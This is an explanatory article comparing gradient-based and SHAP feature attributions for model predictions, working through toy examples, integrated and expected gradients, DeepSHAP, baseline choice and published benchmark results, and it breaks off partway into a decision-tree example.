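# SHAP attribution against a background distribution, compared with the slope at a single point

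## Two measures of a feature's part in a prediction

A predictive model takes a list of features, such as a borrower's income or a patient's age, and returns a number, such as a price or a probability. For many modern models, nobody can see by inspection why an input got the number it did, so researchers have developed methods that explain a single prediction by giving each feature a number. Two such numbers are in common use. The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that take the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over a chosen set of other inputs, and divide it among the features. People call both numbers "importance", and for a linear model, multiplying a feature's slope by a single number gives its SHAP value. But the two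 measure different things and can rank the same features differently.

### The slope at a point

A model f takes an input x = (x_1, …, x_d) with d features. The slope for feature i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i at x. If feature i changes slightly while the other features stay fixed, the change in the output divided by the change in the feature approximates the slope. The slope is the limit of that ratio as the change in the feature approaches zero.

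*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposes explaining a classifier's decision by the list of all d slopes, with f as the probability of the positive class. A positive slope means that a small increase in that feature would raise the probability, and the slope's absolute size gives the strength of the effect. Together, the slopes form a vector that points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest.

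One of their examples is a set of 150 iris flowers from three species, each with four measurements of its petals and sepals. The classifier had to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. For *Iris setosa* the explanation came out as "not versicolor, because the petals are smaller", and for *Iris virginica* as "not versicolor, because the petals are larger". A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have put petal size near the top and lost the difference in direction. (The classifier here was a nearest-neighbour rule, which has no useful slope of its own, so Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth imitation of it and took the slopes of that. The slope needs a model that is smooth at the point in question.)

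The same idea works for images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear score, where the weight on each pixel already shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x a straight-line approximation holds:

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σ (slope of feature i) × (x′_i − x_i)

The slopes now take the place of the weights. If a pixel has a large slope, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. Computing all the slopes takes very little computation, just one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. But the approximation is only good near x, and we can't tell from the slopes alone how near.

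The slope depends on the feature's units. If the output is a risk score and the feature is age, the slope is in points per year, and a slope of 12 points per year equals 1 point per month. Comparing the slopes of age and income therefore means comparing points per year with points per dollar, and changing the currency can reverse their ranking. However, the slope needs no reference input. The model and x fully determine it, but the calculation ignores whether x_i is an ordinary value or a very unusual one.

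### Background, coalition and value function

People who ask why a prediction is so high usually have a comparison in mind. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) give the example of a student whose essay gets a B+ from grading software. It makes more sense to compare that essay with those that got an A−, the next grade up, than with all the essays. SHAP-type methods make the comparison explicit through a background distribution, which is the set or distribution of reference inputs that the prediction is compared against. Z denotes an input drawn from it.

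The next step is to work out what the model would predict from only some of the features. A coalition S is a subset of features whose values count as known, while the rest count as absent. Most models cannot run with holes in their input. An older method, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe under the name Shapley regression values, got round this by training a new model for every subset of features. The cheaper way is to keep the one model and fill the holes from the background:

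v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_rest)]

The marginal value function v(S) is the model's average output over the reference inputs after the features in S are overwritten with their values from x. It equals the average background prediction when S is empty and f(x) when S contains every feature. It is called marginal because the values of the features outside S come from the background regardless of the values in S. A conditional value function draws them given the values in S, and the results differ when features are correlated.

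Merrick and Taly give a toy model small enough to work through by hand. A moving company's software takes two yes/no features, whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter, and recommends only men who are good lifters. The model f is therefore the product of the two features. In the background distribution, 10% of applicants are (0, 0), neither male nor good lifters; 40% are (1, 0), men who are not good lifters; and 50% are (1, 1), men who are good lifters. The prediction to explain is for a (1, 1) applicant, who scores 1.

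The prediction is 1 and the average background prediction is 0.5, so the difference to explain is 0.5. Suppose only "male" is known. With the first feature set to 1 for every reference, the output is 1 for the half who lift well, so the average output v is 0.5, the same as when neither feature is known. If only "good lifter" is known, the output is 1 for the 90% of references who are men, so v is 0.9. With both known, v is 1.

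The amount each feature adds depends on which comes first. If "male" comes first, it adds 0 and "good lifter" adds 0.5. If "good lifter" comes first, it adds 0.4 and "male" adds 0.1.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value settles the matter by averaging over the orders. "Male" gets (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 and "good lifter" gets (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45, which together make up the gap of 0.5. For d features the general formula is

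φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first bracket looks forbidding but has a simple meaning, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain: it is the probability that, in a random ordering of all the features, exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, i arrives first a third of the time, last a third of the time, and after one particular other feature alone a sixth of the time. The number of coalitions doubles with every extra feature, which is why practical methods estimate the sum or exploit the structure of the model.

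The usual defence of averaging over orders is a theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of four properties.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the average background prediction. Symmetry means that two features get equal attributions if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The null-player property gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, if a model averages two smaller models, its attributions are the averages of theirs.

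Sarpong and Commey sketch the argument for uniqueness. We first subtract the average prediction from v, so that knowing nothing is worth 0. In a simple game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some set T and 0 otherwise. Features outside T add nothing, so the null-player property gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable and their shares must sum to 1, so symmetry and completeness give each of them 1 divided by the size of T. Every value function is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines the shares for all value functions.

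Other lists of properties lead to the same formula. Lundberg and Lee used completeness (which they called local accuracy), a condition that missing features get zero, and consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. They left out symmetry because they held that it follows from these three. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample and adds symmetry back, which corrects the theorem without changing the formula.

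These properties are easy to over-interpret because they describe v, which depends on the background as well as on the model. The hiring model treats its two features in exactly the same way, and the applicant has a 1 in both, yet the attribution is 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for the other feature. Merrick and Taly count this against the method, as an artefact of how common each value is in the data. That seems too harsh if the question is how this applicant stands out from the pool, since 90% of the pool is male and being male hardly distinguishes anyone. The criticism is fair if the question is whether the software discriminates against women, because it does so completely and an attribution of 0.05 would be a poor indication of that.

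### Averaging over single baselines

A background can also consist of a single reference input, called a baseline. There is then no expectation to take, and the attributions sum to f(x) − f(baseline). Merrick and Taly prove that the attribution for a whole background is the average of these single-baseline attributions, weighted by how often each baseline occurs. This follows because, for any coalition, v under the whole background is by definition the same weighted average of its values under the individual baselines, and attributions are linear in v.

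We can check this on the hiring model. Against (0, 0), neither feature changes the prediction without the other, so they share the difference of 1 equally and get (0.5, 0.5). Against (1, 0), the applicants differ only in lifting, so the attributions are (0, 1). Against (1, 1), there is no difference to explain, and both features get 0. The average of these attributions, weighted by 10%, 40% and 50%, is 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter", as before.

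Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove the same result and conclude that attributions should be computed against each reference separately and then averaged. An earlier version of their method for neural networks used a single baseline, the average input, in place of the whole background. For non-linear models this gives different attributions. In the hiring example, the average input is (0.9, 0.5), which describes no actual applicant. The attributions against that baseline are 0.075 and 0.475, which add up to 0.55, while the true gap from the average prediction is 0.5.

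### The linear model

For a linear model both measures have exact formulas, and the relation between them is plain. Let

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b

The slope for feature i is w_i, at every input. For the attribution, look at what happens when feature i joins a coalition S. Before it joins, its term in the sum is w_i times the background mean of that feature, mean_i. Afterwards the term is w_i x_i. No other term changes. So feature i adds w_i(x_i − mean_i) whatever S is, and since every order gives the same amount, the average over orders is that amount too:

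φ_i = w_i (x_i − mean_i)

Lundberg and Lee state this formula under the assumption that the features are independent, and credit it to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The derivation doesn't need that assumption when it uses the marginal value function. Lundberg and Lee also give the starting value, to which the attributions are added, as b alone. Completeness requires it to be the average prediction, which is b plus the sum of all the w_j mean_j. The two values are equal only when that sum is zero, as it is when every feature has a mean of zero.

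In this example, two features have weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. The input is (3, 4) and the background means are (1, 4).

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 |
| Value in the input | 3 | 4 |
| Background mean | 1 | 4 |
| Slope | 2 | −1 |
| Attribution | 4 | 0 |

The prediction is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, and the average prediction is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. SHAP attributes the whole difference of 4 to the first feature.

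Raising the second feature by 1 lowers the output by 1, here and everywhere else, so the slope is −1. The feature's attribution is 0 because this input has exactly the average value of it, so it doesn't explain why this prediction is above average. Both calculations are correct. The slope shows what would happen if the second feature changed, and someone who wants to know that would be badly misled if they read the attribution of 0 as "this feature has no effect". The attribution shows how much the feature contributes to setting this input apart, and the slope would be misleading for that purpose.

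At a different input, (1, 9), the slopes are still 2 and −1, but the attributions become 0 and −5 because the first feature is now at its mean. Changing a feature's units also changes its slope but not its attribution. If the first feature is measured in units a hundred times smaller, its slope falls from 2 to 0.02, but its distance from the mean grows by the same factor, so its attribution at the earlier input is still 4.

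The zero in the table is an average, so it can conceal large attributions that cancel. If every reference input has a 4 in the second feature, each single-baseline attribution for that feature is 0. If half the references have a 2 and the other half a 6, the single-baseline attributions are −2 and +2, which also average to 0. Merrick and Taly found this kind of cancellation in a real model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3, which would suggest that it hardly mattered. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with single references, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

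The linear formula, which multiplies each slope by the distance from the mean, can fail for other models, as the hiring model shows. Treated as an ordinary product of two numbers, the model has slopes of 1 and 1 at (1, 1). The distances from the mean are 0.1 and 0.5, so the formula gives 0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.6 instead of the gap of 0.5. The slope changes between the background and the input, so its value at the input alone is not enough to recover the difference. Integrated gradients is one way to address this, by averaging the slope along the path from the background to the input.

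### Origins

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a way to judge what each player in a cooperative game can expect from it. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes it as a central solution concept in cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to single predictions, treating feature values as the players and using sampling to avoid an exponential amount of computation. Baehrens and colleagues' paper on the gradient appeared in the same volume of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, after circulating since December 2009, so both measures were first used to explain individual classifications at almost the same time. Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to deep image classifiers in 2013 and acknowledged that Baehrens's group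 had used a similar technique earlier. Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP in 2017. They pointed out that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and proposed Shapley values as the standard for the whole class. They defined SHAP values with the conditional value function and derived the marginal one as an approximation by assuming that the features are independent.

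## A neural network with zero slope at the input

In the hiring model the slope changed between the background and the input, so its value at the input could not account for the whole difference. A neural network can take this to an extreme, with a slope of exactly zero at an input whose prediction differs a lot from the baseline's. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one feature:

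f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that many neural networks apply between their layers. It returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. So f(x) equals x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x.

The input to explain is x = 2, where the output is 1. The function is flat around this point, so the slope is 0. At the baseline x = 0, the output is 0. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1.

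Replacing the baseline with a background of four equally likely references, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, lowers the attribution to 0.375. The model's outputs for these references are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.625, and its output for the input is 1. The references at 1 and 1.5 add nothing to the attribution because the model gives them the same output as the input.

Suppose x is the dose of a drug and f is its effect. A doctor considering raising the dose from 2 to 2.1 should look at the slope, which correctly predicts no change in the effect. Someone asking whether the drug helped this patient needs the attribution of 1, because the effect would be 0 without the drug. The attribution of 0.375 compares the patient with a group in which most people also took some of the drug. None of the three numbers shows that the effect starts to fall once the dose drops below 1.

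Researchers call this flattening "saturation", and it happens in real networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) ran Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, on a series of images that fade from a baseline image into a photograph. The score for the correct class rose early in the series and then hardly changed. So a pixel's slope at the finished photograph can be tiny even if the network depends heavily on that pixel.

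Sundararajan and colleagues turn the example into a requirement called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature must have a non-zero attribution. The slope fails this requirement, which is a good reason not to use it as an attribution but hardly a fault in the slope itself, since the slope is defined without a baseline.

### From the slope to expected gradients

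The simplest attempt to turn slopes into attributions is gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, point out that for a linear model, multiplying the slope by the input gives the exact Shapley value against a baseline of zero. Unlike the slope, this product doesn't depend on the size of a feature's units, but it does depend on where the scale puts its zero. A temperature of 0 °C gets an attribution of zero, while the same temperature in Fahrenheit gets 32 times the slope. The product also doesn't fix the problem of saturation, since in the example it is 2 × 0 = 0.

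Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, take the slope at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input, average it, and multiply by the distance moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The attribution is the average slope, 0.5, times the distance, 2, which gives the correct value of 1.

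Completeness holds for any number of features. When α grows by a small step, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement. These changes add up to f(x) − f(x′) along the line. Integrated gradients sums each feature's share of the changes separately, so the feature totals also add up to f(x) − f(x′). The argument requires a function that is smooth almost everywhere and has no jumps. ReLU networks qualify despite their occasional corners, but models built from decision trees do not, because their output jumps.

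In practice, we approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were enough, and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. We can use completeness to check whether we have taken enough points. If we take only three in the example, at one third, two thirds and the end of the line, the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, and the attribution comes out as 0.67. It should be 1, so we need more points. We can't use this check to identify which features have the wrong number, or to detect errors that cancel.

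Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, extend the method from one baseline to a background distribution. Their expected gradients are the average of integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the background. The obvious way to compute them is to do a whole integral for every baseline, which soon gets expensive. Erion and colleagues noticed that the integral is itself an average over α, so one round of random sampling can handle both:

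EG_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) × (∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′))]

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a reference x′ from the background and a number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the slopes at the point x′ + α(x − x′), and multiply each by x_i − x′_i.
3. Repeat, and average the results.

With the background of four references, one draw might be x′ = 0.5 and α = 0.2. The point is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.8, where the slope is 1, so the result is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Another draw might be x′ = 0 and α = 0.7. The point is then 1.4, where the slope is 0, so the result is 0. The average over all possible draws is 0.375, the same as the direct calculation. Single draws have a standard deviation of about 0.74, so an average of 100 draws still has a typical error of about 0.07.

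On the hiring model from the previous section, this method gives exactly the Shapley values, 0.05 and 0.45.

Many people encounter this method in software as GradientSHAP. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) describes it as sampling points between baselines and the input, as above, and also adding a little random noise to the input. Despite its name, the method estimates expected gradients, which can differ from Shapley values, as shown below.

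### Passing differences back through the network

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, handles saturation without following a path. Backpropagation normally computes the slope of a network by working backwards from the output and multiplying the slopes of the individual steps. If a ReLU is in its flat part, its slope is 0, and so is every product that includes it. DeepLIFT instead compares each unit's values for the input with its values for a reference, and multiplies by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

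In the example, the value entering the ReLU is 1 − x, which falls by 2, from 1 at the reference x = 0 to −1 at the input x = 2. The ReLU's output falls by 1, from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5, where the ordinary slope would be 0. The subtractions before and after the ReLU each contribute a factor of −1. These factors cancel, so the overall ratio is also 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

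Attribution becomes harder when a unit adds up several features. Take ReLU(x_1 − x_2), with the input (3, 2) and the reference (0, 0). The sum inside the ReLU and the output both rise by 1, so their ratio is 1. DeepLIFT's simpler variant, the Rescale rule, multiplies each feature's contribution to the sum by this ratio, which gives 3 and −2. The Shapley values are 2 and −1, which average each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can change from the reference to the input. The first feature adds 3 if it changes first and 1 if it changes second. The second adds 0 if it changes first, because the ReLU outputs 0 for a negative sum, and −2 if it changes second.

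The RevealCancel rule, a more careful variant, was meant to come closer to the Shapley values. It puts the positive and negative contributions to the sum into separate groups, computes the exact Shapley values of the two groups as if each were one feature, and divides each group's value among its members. Here each group has one member, so the rule gives the correct Shapley values, 2 and −1.

DeepSHAP uses these rules to estimate Shapley values for a whole network, one reference at a time, and then averages over the background. Chen and colleagues tested the rules on ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100), a function simple enough that its Shapley values can be computed exactly. They used a reference of all zeros and 100 random inputs with values between −1,000 and 1,000. Their version of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact values than Rescale, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel.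 They also showed that the same scheme can pass attributions through a chain of different models, such as a neural network that feeds its results into a set of decision trees.

DeepSHAP is fast because each reference needs only about as much work as one backward pass. But as Ancona and colleagues explain, Shapley values for the separate layers do not in general combine into Shapley values for the whole network. One consequence is that the answer can depend on how somebody wrote the network. Consider these two:

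ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The two networks have the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. The Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5) for both, since they depend only on the outputs, and integrated gradients gives the same values here. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a basic requirement that two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. Anyone who wants to know about the model's behaviour will probably agree, because two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function.

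### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients satisfy versions of all four properties that single out the Shapley value, so we might expect the two to be the same. They are not, as this function shows:

f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 × x_2²

The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the input, the slopes are 1 and 2. On the straight line from the baseline, both features equal α, so the slopes are α² and 2α². Their averages are 1/3 and 2/3, and since each feature changes by 1, these are also the integrated gradients. The Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the four corners of the square. If only one feature changes from 0 to 1, the output remains 0. Changing the second feature raises it to 1. Each feature is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2.

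The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers games in which each player is either present or absent. Integrated gradients also use inputs at which every feature is partly present. The method corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect. Ancona and colleagues question how well this extension suits a model with a limited number of features, some of which have a large effect on their own.

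In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show that the two methods agree for any additive model, meaning one whose output is a sum of smooth curves, one for each feature. The methods also agree for products of different features, such as x_1 × x_2 × x_3, and for sums of such products. They can disagree when a feature enters an interaction in a more complicated way, like the square above.

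The proof for products shows where the agreement comes from. Suppose that, instead of moving every feature a fraction α of the way, we move each of the other features the whole way with probability α and leave it at the baseline otherwise. With d features in all, the probability that exactly the k features in some coalition have moved is α^k (1 − α)^(d−k−1). The average of this over all α from 0 to 1 is

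k! (d − k − 1)! / d!

which is the weight in the Shapley formula. So the Shapley value is what we get from switching features on at random, and integrated gradients are what we get from blending. For a product of different features, it makes no difference which we do, because a blend of 0 and 1 in equal parts is 0.5 and so is the average of 0 and 1. For a square it does matter: the square of 0.5 is 0.25, but the average of 0² and 1² is 0.5.

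Here are four functions for comparison, all with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Function | Input | Slopes | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 × x_2 | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x_1 × x_2² | (1, 1) | 1, 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(x_1, x_2) | (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(x_1 + x_2, 1) | (1, 3) | 0, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The function min(x_1, x_2) returns the smaller of its two inputs. Integrated gradients assign all the attribution to x_1 because it is smaller at every point on the line and therefore limits the output. Shapley values split it equally between the two features because the output would have stayed at 0 if either feature had stayed at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, find it "somewhat subjective" which result to prefer.

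This example is a fairly strong argument for the Shapley values. When x_1 stays at 1 and x_2 rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the integrated gradient for x_2 drops from 0.9 to 0, even though the output never falls when x_2 rises. The Shapley value for x_2 goes from 0.45 to 0.5. Ancona and colleagues want nearly identical inputs to have nearly identical attributions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists another desirable property that integrated gradients violate here. If a model's output never falls when a feature's value rises, the feature's attribution shouldn't fall either.

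The last row of the table supports integrated gradients. The function is a two-feature version of the saturated network and depends only on the sum of the features. Sundararajan and Najmi also list the property that attributions for such a function should be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero. An input of (1, 3) should then get 1/4 and 3/4. The Shapley values are equal because either feature alone would have been enough to reach the ceiling. Equal credit seems odd if the features are payments of 1 and 3 into the same account, but it looks right if they are two alarms, either of which would have woken the household.

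How much this matters in practice depends on the model. Feng and colleagues generated 10,000 examples from a formula with several kinds of interaction, including a square and a maximum, trained a ReLU network on them, and computed both attributions for 100 random inputs. They describe the differences as not excessively large and recommend choosing whichever method is more convenient. This was a small simulation with eight features, so the result may not hold for other models. For large images, integrated gradients are more convenient. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding the features one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients need a few hundred at most.

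### Black pixels and the choice of reference image

For image classifiers, the usual baseline is a completely black image, with every pixel at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest it because the network's score for it is close to zero, so the attributions come close to adding up to the score itself. (For text they suggest a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word.)

Integrated gradients contain the factor x_i − x′_i. If a pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline, this factor is 0, and the pixel gets no credit however much the network relies on it. Sturmfels and colleagues show a photograph of a killer whale for which the method fails to highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other colour would cause the same problem for pixels of that colour.

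The zero is correct in one sense, because the attribution compares the photograph with a black image and those pixels are the same in both. Hardly anybody wants to know that, though. People choose black to mean "no information", but the network treats it like any other colour. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. Against a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0.

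They go through several alternatives, each with its own drawback:

- The image farthest from the photograph in colour has no pixel in common with it, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph and so can't represent missing information.
- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail in a natural way, but a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes in the blur and tends to get little credit.
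- An image of random pixels favours no colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance, and those get no credit.

Averaging over many random images evens out the chance matches. We can then replace the random images with real ones, as expected gradients do when the background is the training data. Suppose a pixel is black (0) and three references have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 there. The factors (input minus reference) are then −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9. If the network's score rises as this pixel gets darker, the slopes are negative, so the products are positive and the black pixel gets credit for being darker than in the references.

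Chen and colleagues compared a single baseline with a background distribution on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network that classified about 76% of the test images correctly. In the images they show, DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros gave low attributions to dark regions, while DeepSHAP with 1,000 randomly chosen references attributed importance to dark regions where it made sense. The evidence is a few pictures that the reader has to judge by eye, but the reason for the improvement is clear from the formula.

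Somebody still has to choose the background distribution, so Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether using a set of references merely postpones the problem. One distribution they consider is the input photograph plus random noise. If the noise is weak, all the references lie close to the input, and saturation comes back. In the ReLU example, a background of 1.5 and 2.5 has an average output of 1, so the attribution at x = 2 is 0, the same as the slope. Using real images as references can cause a different problem. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often give too much importance to irrelevant scenery behind the object, probably because other photographs differ from the input in the scenery as well as in the object, so the factor x_i − x′_i is large in both places.

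### Tests against the plain slope

Erion and colleagues compared plain slopes, integrated gradients, expected gradients and a random ranking on synthetic data with correlated features. They trained each model on 900 examples and tested on another 100. The tests keep or remove the features that a method ranks highest, fill the gaps with other values, and measure what happens to the model's output or accuracy. There are 18 versions: keep or remove; rank by the most positive, the most negative or the largest absolute number; and fill the gaps with the mean, with values resampled from the data, or with values estimated from the remaining features. Higher scores are better in all of them. These are the results for the versions that fill with the mean and rank by positive or absolute values:

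| Test | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Plain slope | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, most positive | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove, most positive | 3.612 | 3.539 | 0.035 | −0.053 |
| Keep, largest absolute | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.838 | 0.593 |
| Remove, largest absolute | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.729 | 0.400 |

On the tests that use the sign, the plain slope does hardly better than chance. Most of this is because the sign of an attribution also depends on whether the feature's value is above or below average, as in the linear model in the previous section, and the slope contains no information about that. When the tests ignore the sign, the slope is much better than random and not very far behind the other two. Including gradient times input, or the slope times the distance from the mean, in the comparison would have helped show how much of the advantage comes from averaging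 slopes along a path and how much from a simple multiplication.

The tests also replace removed features with background values, which is the comparison SHAP attributions are designed to describe. A test that changed each feature slightly and measured the change in the output would have favoured the slope.

Expected gradients beat integrated gradients in 17 of the 18 versions, and Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007. The margins in the table are small. The p-value assumes the 18 versions are independent, but they are variations on one test with the same synthetic data, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

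Their other experiments use the two measures during training. They add a penalty for undesirable attributions, such as those that vary wildly between neighbouring pixels. If a measure captures what the network depends on, penalising its attributions should change the network's behaviour. Integrated gradients had been too slow for this, and one earlier group reported training times up to 30 times longer. Expected gradients need only one random draw per example at each training step, because the noise averages out over many steps.

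On CIFAR-10, a penalty on uneven expected gradients more than doubled the network's accuracy on very noisy images but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. The same penalty on plain slopes could not match the improvement on noisy images. In a second experiment, a network used gene activity to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, and the penalty pushed related genes towards similar attributions. This improved the predictions significantly with expected gradients, but with plain slopes the network did no better than one without a penalty. A third experiment predicted patients' survival from just 100 training cases and was repeated 200 times with different samples. Penalties on plain slopes again did worse. Saturation would account for this pattern, since a network can have a small slope at every training example and still depend heavily on the feature. However,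 these experiments test the measures as training tools, not as explanations for people, who have different needs.

More recently, Cedro and Chlebus tested much larger networks. They trained 11 image classifiers, with 7 to 303 million parameters, on three sets of images: chest X-rays with COVID-19 infections, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Each set comes with masks showing the infected area, the animal or the collapse. For each explanation, they took the top-ranked pixels, as many as the mask contains, and calculated the fraction that fell inside the mask. They did this for 200 test images in each of three training runs. The table gives the averages over the 11 networks and the average share of the image that the mask covers, which is roughly what a random ranking would score.

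| Images | Plain slope | GradientSHAP | Share covered by mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.282 | 0.217 | 0.181 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.297 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

The plain slope did better than GradientSHAP on the COVID-19 images for all 11 networks, and there was practically no difference on the other two sets. Cedro and Chlebus studied whether larger networks get better explanations (mostly they don't), so their significance tests compare networks and never the slope with GradientSHAP. But the gap on the COVID-19 images is about 0.065, and the results varied by no more than about 0.02 between training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

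The reason the slope does better there is less clear. Integrated gradients scored within 0.004 of GradientSHAP for all 11 networks on those images. Both methods average along a path and multiply by the distance from a baseline, while the plain slope does neither. The multiplication could well be responsible, because it moves pixels up or down the ranking according to their brightness, and the brightest parts of an X-ray are not necessarily the infected ones.

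The masks are also an imperfect standard. They mark where a doctor would look, but a network may reach the right answer from something else in the picture, and a faithful explanation would then score badly. Cedro and Chlebus suspect this happened with the pneumothorax images, where the networks classified reasonably well but every method scored close to zero. The slope and GradientSHAP did both pass a basic check that they depend on what the network has learned. When Cedro and Chlebus replaced the weights in ten layers of a pretrained network with random ones, the maps from both methods lost almost all their resemblance to the originals.

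## A mortality model built from decision trees

A decision tree has a slope of zero almost everywhere, not just in part of its range like a saturated network. The tree consists of yes/no tests, called splits, such as whether a person is younger than 55. Each result leads to another split or to a leaf, which holds the output. Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same output, so a small change in age usually has no effect. The output can jump at 55, and the slope is undefined at such a jump.

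Most tree models in use add or average the outputs of many trees. The combined output still consists of flat stretches and jumps, even if its graph looks smooth from a distance. Integrated gradients also fail here because they miss the jumps. We could sensibly run the model again with the person ten years older, but the result would depend on the choice of ten years. SHAP uses only the model's outputs, so it works despite the jumps.

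### Fever and cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small trees that predict a risk score from two symptoms, fever and cough. Patients are equally likely to have neither symptom, only a fever, only a cough, or both. Model A gives 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Model B gives the same scores plus 10 for anyone with a cough. The paper explains each model's score for a patient with both symptoms.

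In Model A the average score is 20. If only the fever is known, half the patients in the background have a cough and score 80, so the average score is 40. The average is also 40 if only the cough is known. The first symptom revealed adds 20 and the second adds 40, so averaging over the two orders gives each symptom an attribution of 30.

In Model B the average score is 25 and this patient scores 90. The average output is 45 if only the fever is known and 50 if only the cough is known. The fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 30. The cough adds 25 or 45, which averages to 35. The extra 10 points for a cough raise its attribution by only 5, because half the patients have a cough and the average score already includes their points.

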